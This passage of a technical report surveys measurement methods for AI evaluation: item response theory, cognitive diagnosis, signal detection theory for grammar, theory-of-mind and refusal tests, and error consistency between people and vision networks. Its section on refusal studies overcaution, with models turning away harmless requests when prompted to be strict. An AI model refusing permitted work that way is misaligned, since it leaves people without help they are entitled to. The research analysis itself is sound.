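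The factor names are the weakest part of the study. In a forum post also called *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, the researchers admit that they "eyeballed carefully" the groupings and that the labels need more validation. Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench both consist of harmful requests, yet the first helps define "truthfulness" and the second falls under "contextual harm". The groups also coincide with how the benchmarks were scored. The two benchmarks in the third factor are the only ones in the suite scored by matching set phrases, and language models judged all four in the first. A model that words its refusals unusually could lose points on both phrase-matched benchmarks for that reason alone. The scoring method cannot explain why OR-Bench-Hard runs against the others in its group, but it could account for much of the third factor. Rescoring all eight benchmarks with the same judge would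 show how much of that factor it explains.

### Deciding on the abilities in advance

Researchers can avoid having to interpret dimensions afterwards by specifying the abilities first. Cognitive diagnosis models, which come from educational testing, start from a table called a Q-matrix, which shows the skills that each item requires. Here is a small invented one, with a system's results in the last column:

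| Item | Needs algebra | Needs geometry | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve an equation | 1 | 0 | Passed |
| Find an angle | 0 | 1 | Failed |
| Find a length by solving an equation | 1 | 1 | Failed |

In the simplest models of this kind, a system either has a skill or lacks it. A system with every skill an item requires passes unless it slips, and a system missing any of them fails unless it guesses correctly. Suppose a system passes an algebra item, fails a geometry item and fails an item that requires both skills. Suppose also that slips happen 10% of the time and lucky guesses 20%, and that all four combinations of the two skills are equally likely beforehand. If the system has algebra but not geometry, the chance of these three results is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.576. The chance is 0.128 if it has neither skill, 0.016 if it has only geometry, and 0.009 if it has both. Dividing 0.576 by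 the sum of the four gives a 79% probability that the system has algebra but not geometry, which we could not have inferred from its accuracy of one in three alone.

*Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used a more elaborate version, with graded abilities instead of yes-or-no skills, to measure 35 mathematical abilities in 41 language models. A language model proposed the abilities and filled in the Q-matrix. Experts reviewed the full list of abilities and spot-checked a tenth of the matrix entries. The team left some questions out of the fitting and then predicted which of them each model would get right, using only the abilities listed for each question.

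The accuracy of these predictions is measured by AUC, the probability that a question the model solved had received a higher predicted chance of success than one it failed. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The results ranged from 0.80 to 0.89 within a benchmark and from 0.77 to 0.86 when the abilities came from a different benchmark. However, the baselines are weak. Two of them gave a model the same predicted chance on every new question, which results in an AUC of 0.5 by definition. Some skills may also just mark questions that are harder for every model, so a short list of rough difficulty labels might have predicted almost as well.

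Zhang and colleagues also compared each ability's estimates across benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.66. This would be good evidence of separate abilities if algebra estimates from one benchmark predicted algebra estimates from another better than geometry estimates did. Without that comparison, the correlation could come from strong models being good at everything, a possibility this report discusses later as a general factor.

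Measurement layouts can infer the abilities of a single system from its results, without data from a population of systems. In *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) do this by first specifying how known features of a task should interact with the system's abilities. For 69 tasks in the Animal-AI Olympics, they assumed that an agent had to see the reward and reach it. The chance of seeing it depends on the agent's visual ability and the reward's size, while the chance of reaching it depends on the agent's navigation ability, the distance, whether the reward is behind the agent, and any preference for left or right. They multiplied the two chances and allowed for some noise, so an agent with a 90% chance of reaching a reward and a 30% chance of seeing it would succeed about 27% of the time. Unlike in the compensatory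 formula above, strong navigation ability cannot make up for poor sight.

For Juohmaru, the agent that failed in the cases one would expect, the inferred navigation ability was 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 5.3, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. The estimate is this uncertain because 69 results are not many for estimating two abilities, a bias and a level of noise. Burden and colleagues tested the predictions by repeatedly holding out a fifth of the tasks. For agents with overall success rates between 20% and 70%, the layout predicted individual results better than the success rate alone. The results of agents that nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed varied too little to leave much to predict.

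In a harder test, half of the team designed 30 simulated agents with known abilities. The other half tried to work out those abilities from the agents' results on tests of object permanence, the understanding that objects still exist when they are out of sight. This second group described about 75% of the agents correctly, and was especially good at finding the single weakness of an otherwise capable agent. It missed the "fraudsters", which imitated object permanence with tricks such as going to where the reward was last visible. It also misjudged an agent that had object permanence only in tasks with cups, because the layout had no term for the type of task. Fixing the abilities in advance makes the estimates easier to interpret, but the method will misread any system that succeeds in a way the layout doesn't include.

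*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou et al., 2025) describes ADeLe, which replaces hand-built task features with general scales of demand. Each item gets ratings for how much it demands of various abilities and for "Unguessability", which is how hard it is to get the answer right by guessing. Because these ratings depend on the item's content, they don't change when a new system or item joins the data, as IRT difficulties can. An evaluator can also rate a new item before any system has attempted it, then predict how a system will do by comparing its abilities with the item's demands. This works only if the ratings capture what is hard for that system. A rater would probably give the same scores to decoding a cipher with a shift of 12 and one with a shift of 13, but GPT-4 did much better with a shift of 13.

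### Dependent items, related models and small samples

All the IRT formulas above assume that, once a system's ability is fixed, its result on one item doesn't help predict its result on another. Items that share a reading passage, a prompt template or a source document often violate this assumption. The estimated ability then looks more certain than it is, as it would with the 50 versions of each problem in GSM-Symbolic. Questions on the same passage will also seem to separate stronger systems from weaker ones very well, because their results agree so closely. In a multidimensional analysis, a large group of such questions can produce a dimension that reflects only the shared text.

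Like the items, the systems are not independent of one another. In the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 36 of the 192 language models came from Alibaba, and two entries in the catalogue they used appeared to be the same model under different names. If a developer trains a family of models on the same data, a trait those models share can look like a general dimension along which language models differ. Adding more models from that family makes the dimension look better established without providing much new evidence.

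Stewart and colleagues looked for family effects using differential item functioning, a method exam boards use to find unfair questions. They matched models from OpenAI and Anthropic on overall ability to refuse harmful requests and found that the two companies' models still performed differently on 13 of the 398 items. When they matched the models separately on direct, contextual and copyright items, only one difference remained. The other differences may have arisen because one score had mixed several abilities. But Stewart and colleagues point out that narrower matching can also hide real differences between developers. With only 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic, the test could also have missed many of them.

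The small number of systems is also a problem. Human exams often have thousands of test-takers and a few dozen questions, while AI benchmarks often have thousands of questions and about a hundred models. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested four ways of fitting IRT models under 18,000 simulated conditions based on six widely used benchmarks. The classical methods could become impossible to run on large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few AI models, or when the models' abilities were not normally distributed, for example because they fell into weak and strong clusters. Analysts can run a similar check on their own results by simulating a new response matrix from the fitted abilities and difficulties, refitting the IRT model, and checking whether it produces the same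 ranking.

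## Telling ability apart from a leaning towards one answer

Many tests consist of yes/no questions, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or a request is harmful. The score then depends both on how well a system tells the two kinds of case apart and on how readily it answers yes. If an IRT model is fitted to right and wrong answers, its estimate of ability can partly reflect this readiness to answer yes. Signal detection theory measures the two separately. David Green, the hearing researcher who called for a "molecular" psychophysics, co-wrote the standard account of the theory in 1966.

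### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

Suppose a model judges whether sentences are acceptable. Accepting an acceptable sentence is a hit, and rejecting one is a miss. Accepting an unacceptable sentence is a false alarm, and rejecting one is a correct rejection. The hit rate H is the share of acceptable sentences that the model accepts, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of unacceptable sentences that it accepts. The miss rate is then 1 − H, and the correct-rejection rate is 1 − F.

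The theory assumes that each sentence gives the model some amount of evidence that it is acceptable, and that the model says yes whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. The evidence follows one bell curve for acceptable sentences and another, lower down, for unacceptable ones. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models deciding when to act, defines sensitivity, d′, as the distance between the two curves in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them:

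$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

The function z converts a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve with that proportion of the area below it, measured in standard deviations from the mean. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84%, and about −1 for 16%. A d′ of 0 means the model cannot tell the two kinds of sentence apart. A negative c means it leans towards yes, and a positive c means it leans towards no.

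Here are two invented models that each judge 100 acceptable and 100 unacceptable sentences:

| | Acceptable sentences accepted | Unacceptable sentences accepted | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95 | 45 | 75% | 1.77 | −0.76 |
| Model B | 75 | 25 | 75% | 1.35 | 0 |

For A, z(0.95) = 1.645 and z(0.45) = −0.126, so d′ = 1.645 + 0.126 ≈ 1.77 and c = −(1.645 − 0.126)/2 ≈ −0.76. A is better at telling the sentences apart but has a strong bias towards yes.

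The two models need different fixes. If a developer moved A's threshold to the midpoint, for example by instructing A to be stricter, A's accuracy would rise to about 81%. B's threshold is already at the midpoint, so B can improve only by getting better at telling the sentences apart.

Meanwhile, the better model to use depends on what share of the sentences are acceptable. If 90% are, A gets 91% right and B still gets 75%. If only 10% are, A drops to 59% while B stays at 75%. A bias can also be useful. When 90% of sentences are acceptable, the threshold that maximises A's accuracy has a c of about −1.24, so A would do better by saying yes even more often than it does.

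### The dispute over grammar judgements

Linguists have argued over a case much like this one. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked three OpenAI models "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" They used 80 sentences, half of them ungrammatical, which covered eight phenomena such as the order of adverbs. They put each sentence to each model ten times. The three accuracies did not differ significantly, but the shares of yes answers ranged from 60% to 89%. Because half the sentences were grammatical, the published accuracies and yes-rates imply the other figures in this table:

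| | Accuracy | Yes answers | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci2 | 59% | 60% | 69% | 51% | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| davinci3 | 56% | 89% | 95% | 84% | 0.6 | −1.3 |
| ChatGPT | 57% | 75% | 82% | 68% | 0.4 | −0.7 |

Dentella and colleagues' own calculation, which took each phenomenon separately, gave a d′ of about 0.63 and no difference between the models. Davinci3 was almost always right on grammatical sentences because it answered yes to nearly everything. This bias probably also explains why its answers were the most stable of the three, since a model that always answers yes gives the same answer every time. The 80 people who judged the same sentences did far better on the ungrammatical ones. The researchers concluded that the models were not sensitive to violations of grammar and that nobody should yet treat them as theories of human language.

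Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, replied that the question tests whether a model knows what "grammatically correct" means as well as whether it knows grammar. For each sentence, they wrote a counterpart that differed only in the grammatical feature being tested, then compared the probabilities that davinci2 and davinci3 assigned to the two sentences. The models assigned the grammatical sentence the higher probability in all or nearly all pairs for every phenomenon except centre embedding, in which clauses sit inside one another. People scored only 47% on centre-embedded sentences.

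They also repeated the yes/no test with the human participants' instructions, which were to answer C or N. The yes-bias disappeared in every model except davinci2, but davinci3 still performed near chance, as expected from its d′ of 0.6. At that d′, even a perfectly placed threshold gives an accuracy of only about 63%, so bias was not the main reason for davinci3's low score.

In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) objected that people judge sentences one at a time and do not need a counterpart for comparison. They argued that if a model's probabilities reflect grammar, some threshold should separate the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones. The best threshold they found classified only 60% of the sentences correctly for davinci2 and 58% for davinci3, close to the accuracy of the models' original answers.

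Both results can be true of the same model. Comparing two sentences requires no threshold, so a bias towards yes cannot affect the outcome. The comparison also cancels the effect of anything the sentences share, such as their length or an unusual topic. Suppose that such differences between sentences give their log-probabilities a standard deviation of 10, and that a grammatical error lowers the log-probability by 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 3. The grammatical sentence then has the higher log-probability in 95% of matched pairs, but the best single threshold classifies only about 60% of sentences correctly.

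*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a formal theory, in which a sentence's probability depends on both its message and its grammar. For example, GPT-2 assigns a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons. Across 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were correlated, as the theory predicts. In the English tests, models gave the grammatical sentence in a pair the higher probability about 80% of the time. When sentences were not paired, the chance that a random grammatical sentence scored higher than a random ungrammatical one (the AUC) never exceeded 0.75, even with corrections for length and word frequency.

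The threshold test is therefore not a fair test of whether a model has learned grammar, because a model loses marks for reflecting how common different messages are. Leivada and colleagues' claim about behaviour is better supported. A user who asks davinci3 whether a sentence is correct gets an answer little better than a guess, regardless of the model's accuracy on pairs.

Later models did better on the original question. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2025), in *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, report that GPT-4 scored 80% on four of the phenomena, against 76% for people. They collected GPT-4's answers in September 2023, when the test sentences were already public. GPT-4 got 93.5% of the grammatical sentences right and was the only model to beat chance on the ungrammatical ones. They conclude that it did not have the yes-bias. But these accuracies imply a false-alarm rate of about a third,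 a d′ of about 1.9 and a c of about −0.5, so GPT-4 still leaned towards yes. It beat chance on the ungrammatical sentences because its sensitivity was much higher.

Some of the false alarms may reflect disagreement with the answer key. In the 2023 data, 43% of participants accepted adverb sentences such as "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the key counts as ungrammatical. *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements* reports that GPT-4o's judgements agreed well with those of ordinary people, and moved towards the idealised key when the prompt asked for the judgement of a linguist with a PhD in syntax.

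The sceptics have since tested a reasoning model, OpenAI's o3-mini-high. *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT* (Murphy, Leivada and colleagues, December 2025) reported that the model accepted a sentence with a missing verb. It also accepted "Fewer athletes have been to Beijing than I have", which sounds fine but makes no coherent comparison. The study used a few dozen prompts, ran each three times and gave only descriptive statistics. The accepted sentences are false alarms, and measuring sensitivity would also require a hit rate on similar but grammatical sentences. None of these studies tested the leading models of 2026.

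### Faux pas and the reluctance to commit

A test cannot separate ability from bias if the right answer is always the same. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, ran into this problem with a standard test of whether people recognise a faux pas. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa calls them horrible. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. The correct answer is no, as it is for the equivalent question in every story.

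GPT-4 scored well below people on the faux pas test, but matched or beat them on the study's other tests, which covered false beliefs, irony, hints and misdirection. GPT-3.5 got almost nothing right on the faux pas test. LLaMA2-70B, otherwise the weakest of the three models, beat the human participants on it, scoring 100% in all but one of its 15 sessions.

The GPT models answered that the speaker did know in only two of 349 responses. In the vast majority of their errors, they answered that the story did not give enough information. The researchers considered three explanations. The models might be unable to infer what the speaker knew, produce several possibilities but be unable to rank them, or find the most likely one but refuse to commit to it.

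To decide between these, the researchers instead asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or did not know. GPT-4 then answered every item correctly, and GPT-3.5 improved too. This is good evidence against an inability to rank the possibilities, since a model choosing between them at random would have been right about half the time.

However, a model that always attributes ignorance would also get a perfect score on the reworded question, so the researchers varied how likely it was that the speaker knew. They found that LLaMA2 only appeared to be better, possibly because it was biased towards attributing ignorance, whereas GPT made errors because it was too cautious about drawing conclusions. The original scores had therefore ranked the models almost in reverse order of ability.

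Those models are now outdated, and there is little similar newer work. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 models with publicly available weights on the study's false-belief stories, but not its faux pas stories. The models averaged 77%, against 98% for people. Between 16 and 34 models answered all 14 main questions correctly, depending on how the researchers presented the questions.

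### CogBattery's comparison with people

CogBattery covers 13 classic psychological tasks in text form and compares each model with published data from people. The models range from under half a billion parameters to 141 billion. In the 2-back task, the model reads a series of letters and labels each one by whether it matches the letter two places earlier. Some non-matching letters are lures, which resemble a match because the same letter appeared nearby. People wrongly accept lures more often than other non-matching letters, and so did the models. Someone who looked only for this effect would have concluded that the models were human-like.

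The models also accepted 33% of the ordinary non-matching letters, compared with 7% for people. Sixteen of the models gave nearly the same answer every time, but the excess was almost as large without them. The models accepted true matches only 5 percentage points more often than lures, compared with 37 points for people, so much of the problem was poor discrimination rather than a simple bias towards answering "match". The excess remained in seven of the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, although the three models that reason before answering separated matches from lures better than people did.

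Hou and colleagues also examined confidence, where the same distinction applies. A system can be too confident in general, which is a bias, or its confidence can fail to separate its right answers from its wrong ones, which is low sensitivity. On two-choice general-knowledge questions, the models averaged 66% correct with 86% stated confidence, while people averaged 72% correct with 79% confidence. The chance that a right answer came with higher confidence than a wrong one (the AUC) was 0.57 for the models and 0.71 for people.

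For 41 of the models, the researchers could also read the probabilities assigned to the two possible answers. These were more informative than the confidence the models stated, with an AUC of 0.76, so the weak results come from how the models express their confidence in words.

A betting task shows that bias can completely determine a model's answers. After deciding whether each string of letters followed a hidden grammar, the models bet either one or two sweets on their answer. Of the 54 models, 37 always placed the same bet, including Gemma3 27B, which classified 87% of the strings correctly but always bet one sweet. When the researchers reran the task with the letters for the two bets swapped, 30 of 51 models nearly always chose the same letter whichever bet it stood for, so their bets measured a preference for a label.

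The researchers also tested whether psychologists' categories for people apply to the models. They put the 13 tasks into five groups, such as working memory and social reasoning, and predicted each model family's score on one task from its scores on the other 12. Knowing which tasks belonged to the same group reduced the prediction error by 3%, with an interval from −6% to 6%. Of all 600,600 ways to divide the tasks into groups of the same sizes, 15% did at least as well. In simulations with groups about as distinct as they are in people, the psychologists' grouping nearly always ranked in the top 5%, so the test could have detected groups like these. The labels did not help to predict the models' scores, but this does not show that the models lack working memory or social reasoning.

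The comparisons with people are rough because no person took the text versions, and the models could see the whole series of letters while people had to remember it. The study also didn't include any proprietary models.

### Refusal as a criterion

Signal detection theory also applies to refusals. If harmful requests are the signal and refusing is the yes answer, refusing a harmful request is a hit and refusing a harmless one is a false alarm. A benchmark such as HarmBench has no harmless requests, so it measures only the hit rate, and a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Even in WildJailbreak, only one prompt in nine was harmless, according to BenchMIRT's audit. If models differ mainly in their criterion, those that do well on such benchmarks should do badly on tests of harmless requests, and vice versa, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found.

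Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, measured d′ and c for 13 models under different system prompts, which are instructions that a developer puts before a user's request. They wrote eight families of prompts, including ones that told the model to answer directly, to refuse anything that might enable harm, or to ask when the user's intent was unclear. The ten open-weight models each received 850 requests from HarmBench and XSTest. XSTest pairs safe requests that look dangerous with unsafe ones.

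Prompt family accounted for 29% of the variation in the criterion (c) that other factors left unexplained, but only 8% of that in d′. The average c was 0.55 under prompts to answer and 0.30 under prompts to refuse, and all 13 models had a lower c under prompts to refuse. More explicit prompts also made models more likely to refuse, but did not reliably make them better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Models, by contrast, differed greatly from one another in both d′ and c.

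The trade-off from such a shift depends on how common harmful requests are. At the higher criterion, a model with a d′ of 2.3 would refuse about 72% of harmful requests and 4% of harmless ones. At the lower criterion, it would refuse about 80% of harmful requests and 7% of harmless ones. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the stricter prompt stops about eight more harmful requests in every 100,000 and turns away about 2,900 more harmless ones. Everyday requests rarely look as dangerous as the safe ones in XSTest, so the real increase in refusals of harmless requests would be smaller. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires raising d′, which a system prompt seems unlikely to do on this evidence.

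The results for the newest models are much less certain. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30 XSTest requests each, because of the expense. With so few items, d′ is very sensitive to single errors. Rates of 0% and 100% have infinite z-values, so analysts usually add a half to each count and one to each total. With this correction, a model that makes no errors on 15 harmful and 15 harmless requests gets a d′ of 3.7, and a single error lowers it to 3.2.

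For the open-weight models, the mix of benchmarks is a bigger concern. All the harmless requests came from XSTest but most of the harmful ones came from HarmBench, so part of d′ may reflect differences between the two benchmarks other than harmfulness.

### What the formulas assume

The formulas for d′ and c assume that the evidence varies by the same amount for both kinds of item. If it does, plotting z(H) against z(F) as the threshold moves gives a straight line with a slope of 1. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026), which studied how well models tell their correct answers from their incorrect ones, found slopes between 0.52 and 0.84. The slope for human recognition memory is about 0.80, so human data also violate the assumption, though by less than the data from some of the models.

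Unequal spreads can make a change in bias look like a change in ability. Suppose that the evidence has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for one kind of item, and a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 2 for the other. With the threshold at 0, the formula gives a d′ of 0.75. Moving the threshold to 1.5 doubles d′ to 1.5, although the evidence is the same. In the refusal study, prompts to answer produced the strictest threshold for refusing and a slightly higher d′ than some other prompts (2.46, against 2.25 for prompts to rely on evidence). Unequal spreads could account for some of that difference.

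When a model gives a graded score instead of a yes or no, the AUC avoids the problem because it does not depend on a threshold. *Represented but misread* (2026), which asked models whether texts were written by a person or an AI system, calculated sensitivity as d′ = √2 · z(AUC).

The theory also assumes that the threshold stays the same throughout the test. Suppose a model with a d′ of 2 leans strongly towards yes (c = −1) when "yes" is the first option, and equally strongly towards no when it is the second. An evaluator who pools the two halves of the test will find no bias and a d′ of only 1.3. *Represented but misread* found that answers often did depend on the order of the options. It then tested the theory by changing the order, and by telling the model that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts came from AI systems. Either change should move the threshold without changing sensitivity. Temperature,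 the setting that controls how random a model's output is, would not suit this check, because *LLMs as Signal Detectors* found that it changed both.

Finally, the formulas allow only two responses. GPT-4's answer of "not enough information" was neither yes nor no, but the faux pas test scored it as wrong. Gupta and Tanwisuth counted everything other than a refusal as a failure to refuse, so a model that met a harmful request with a clarifying question or a safe alternative scored a miss, as if it had complied. They also sorted the responses into six types, including clarification and safe help, and found that the system prompt changed how often each type occurred.

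## Comparing two systems error by error

Two systems can have the same accuracy, and even the same sensitivity and response bias, yet fail on different items. Cars 2 and 3 in the first section matched each other's success rates in both clear weather and fog, but had the same result on only four of the eight journeys. Comparing errors item by item helps show whether two systems work in a similar way, which matters when researchers propose an artificial network as a model of human vision. It also helps show whether a second system would catch the first one's mistakes.

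### Correcting agreement for chance

The obvious measure of agreement between two systems is the share of items that both get right or both get wrong, but this share depends heavily on accuracy. If two systems whose errors are independent each get 95% of items right, both will be right on about 90.25% of items and both wrong on about 0.25%, so they will agree on about 90.5%. If each gets only 50% right, they will agree on about half.

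Error consistency corrects for this in three steps. The first is to calculate the observed overlap, the share of items on which the two results match. The second is to calculate the overlap that two unrelated systems with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ would have:

$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

The third is to divide the excess over chance by the largest excess possible:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

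This is Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between raters from 1960, applied to whether each answer is right. For two systems with accuracies of 80%, the expected overlap is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. Here are three ways their results on 100 items could line up:

| | Both right | Only one right | Both wrong | Observed overlap | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly shared errors | 75 | 10 | 15 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
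| Unrelated errors | 64 | 32 | 4 | 0.68 | 0 |
| No shared errors | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0.60 | −0.25 |

In the first row, κ is (0.90 − 0.68)/0.32, or about 0.69. For Cars 2 and 3, the observed overlap is 0.50, the expected overlap is 0.53 and κ is −0.07. Their failures therefore coincide slightly less often than they would by chance.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) give κ a more intuitive meaning in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. Suppose the second system copies the first one's result, right or wrong, on some share of the items and is right or wrong independently on the rest. If the two systems are equally accurate, κ is the share copied. The systems in the first row overlap as much as if one had copied 69% of its results from the other.

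### People, ordinary networks and a "brain-like" network

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) introduced error consistency in *Beyond accuracy*, taking up David Green's idea of a molecular psychophysics. They wanted to know whether convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the standard kind of image classifier, recognise objects the way people do. On ordinary photographs, CNNs and people both get about 96% right, which leaves few errors to compare. They therefore used results from an earlier experiment with altered images, in which ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. The images included 160 line drawings, 160 silhouettes and 1,280 cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another.

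They compared these people with 16 standard CNNs and with CORnet-S, a network whose design imitates the brain by feeding signals back through loops. CORnet-S had done exceptionally well on Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks partly by how well their internal activity predicts the activity of neurons in primates. Its developers called it the "current best model of the primate ventral visual stream", the brain pathway that recognises objects. On the cue-conflict images, the average error consistencies were as follows:

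| Pair | κ |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet (a CNN from 2012) and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 (a standard CNN) and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

CORnet-S made errors no more like people's than an ordinary network without loops did, and its errors were very nearly the same as that network's. Even the two least similar people were more alike in their errors than CORnet-S and the person it most resembled. These results show that a network can lead at predicting neural activity without making human-like errors, and that adding loops does not by itself change which images a network gets wrong.

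The standard CNNs' errors were also more alike than people's were, on all three kinds of altered image. The closest pair, at 0.793, had quite different designs, one with 121 layers and the other with 18. More accurate networks made more human-like errors on silhouettes, but not on line drawings or cue-conflict images. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and CNNs very likely use different strategies.

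### What shared errors can prove

Geirhos and colleagues point out that shared errors are necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy. Their example is two sorting programs, Quicksort and Mergesort, which follow different steps but always produce the same list, so no one could tell them apart from the output alone.

A more common reason for caution with test items is that some are hard for almost any method. Suppose two systems each solve 95% of the easy half of a test and 65% of the hard half, but are otherwise unrelated. Both are 80% accurate. Their results match on 90.5% of the easy items and 54.5% of the hard ones, or 72.5% overall, so κ is 0.14. Similarly, a person and a network can get a blurred photograph wrong for different reasons, and it still counts as a shared error.

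The claim that shared errors are necessary also needs qualifying, because the same system may make different errors each time it is tested. If a language model chooses its answers partly at random and has an 80% chance of success on every item, two runs of the model will have an expected κ of zero. A low κ is therefore evidence of different methods only if each system's results are reasonably repeatable. People are inconsistent too, so a network's κ in the cue-conflict experiment should be compared with the 0.331 between two people rather than with a perfect score of 1. Values below 0.1 are low even by that standard.

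### Accuracy gaps, shared biases and small samples

The formula for κ removes the agreement that accuracy alone would produce, but it does not make κ independent of accuracy. If one system solves every item and another solves 80%, the observed and expected overlaps are both 0.80, so κ is zero whatever the second system does. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, derive a general limit. If the accuracies differ by d, then

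$$\kappa \le \frac{(1-d)^2}{1+d^2}$$

People averaged 75% accuracy on the silhouettes and the CNNs averaged 54%. Any accuracy gap of 0.21 limits κ to about 0.60, and for these two accuracies the limit is 0.56. Two people with similar accuracies don't have this limit, so they have an advantage over a person paired with a CNN even before considering which images each got wrong.

A shared response bias can also raise κ. In the extreme case, two systems that answer yes to everything on a balanced yes/no test are both right on every yes item and both wrong on every no item, so their κ is 1 even though neither has used any evidence. Qian and colleagues suspected a milder form of this bias among the CNNs. The networks had learned 1,000 fine-grained categories, and the earlier study had averaged the probabilities of related categories to choose among 16 broad ones. On the line drawings, this averaging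 biased the networks strongly towards some answers. When Qian and colleagues instead fitted a new classifier to the networks' output, the very high agreement between networks largely disappeared.

Their alternative measure, decision variable correlation, compares the evidence behind two systems' choices rather than the choices themselves. In signal detection terms, it is the correlation between the strength of each system's evidence, say for cat over dog, across images of the same category. Moving a system's decision threshold changes its answers and accuracy but not the correlation.

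Qian and colleagues applied this to recordings from the visual cortex of two macaques viewing 3,200 images of objects in eight categories. For each pair of categories, they found the combination of neural signals that best separated the two and used its value for each image as the evidence. They did the same with the internal activity of 43 image networks, and corrected for measurement noise. The correlation was 0.57 between the monkeys and averaged 0.29 between a network and a monkey. The networks were about as similar to one another as the monkeys were. The study therefore supports the claim that networks differ from primates, but not that they are all unusually alike.

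More accurate networks were also less similar to the monkeys (correlation −0.70). This only partly tests the 2020 findings, because the study used just two monkeys and relied on neural recordings rather than the monkeys' choices. Objects such as chairs and planes may also mean less to monkeys than to people.

κ is also a noisy measure, however it is used. Klein and colleagues simulated pairs of classifiers with a true κ of 0.5 and found that, with 400 trials, the 95% confidence interval spans about 0.2. With the 160 line drawings of the 2020 study, it would span roughly 0.3. For existing results, they recommend estimating the interval by repeatedly drawing items at random from the data, with replacement, and recalculating κ each time.

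They did this for a 2021 benchmark that compared 52 networks with people on 17 kinds of altered image. The gap between people and networks held up, but each network's interval overlapped with its neighbours' in the ranking. On the part of Brain-Score that uses the same human data, one network was clearly the most consistent with people, but any of the next ten could have been second. Klein and colleagues suggest at least 1,000 trials per system and an accuracy of about 75%, because κ becomes unstable when either system makes very few errors.

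### Newer vision models

The CNNs of 2020 are now outdated. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), the benchmark by Geirhos and other colleagues, included newer designs. In the re-analysis by Klein and colleagues, the network most consistent with people was a version of CLIP, which learns from images paired with text from the web. CLIP is also much more accurate than older networks on unusual images, which raises the limit on its κ. Qian and colleagues suggest that this could explain some of its apparent similarity to people.

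Models may do well on the older tests partly because they saw similar images in training. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) show in *LAION-C* that web-scale training sets already contain blurred, noisy and otherwise degraded pictures much like those in the tests. They designed six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of smaller pictures, and tested 19 people and 58 vision models on them. The best models matched or beat the best people, so accuracy alone would no longer reveal a difference between them.

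In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) looked for that difference in the errors. They reanalysed the 2021 human data, grouping the distortions by how much each lowered people's accuracy, because a setting of 5 on a blur scale may not be as hard as a 5 on a contrast scale. They discarded images that people recognised only at chance level, since errors on those images are little more than guesses. Besides κ, they measured how often two observers who were both wrong chose the same wrong category.

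Models that combine vision and language, such as CLIP, were the most consistently human-like. Among image-only models, CNNs made more human-like errors than vision transformers on moderately distorted images, but less human-like errors on severely distorted ones. The transformers were often more accurate on clear images, so the more accurate design was not always the more human-like. No model agreed with people nearly as closely as two people agreed with each other. Part of that gap may reflect differences in accuracy, because grouping images by how hard people find them does not make people and models equally accurate.

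The same pattern has appeared outside object recognition. *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) tested people and models on six chart-reading assessments. To estimate how closely a model's errors could match people's, the researchers split the human participants into random halves and correlated the halves' errors. GPT-4V's errors were the most similar to people's, but all the models' errors were still reliably distinguishable from them. These studies do not cover the leading multimodal models of 2026.

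### When language models choose the same wrong answer

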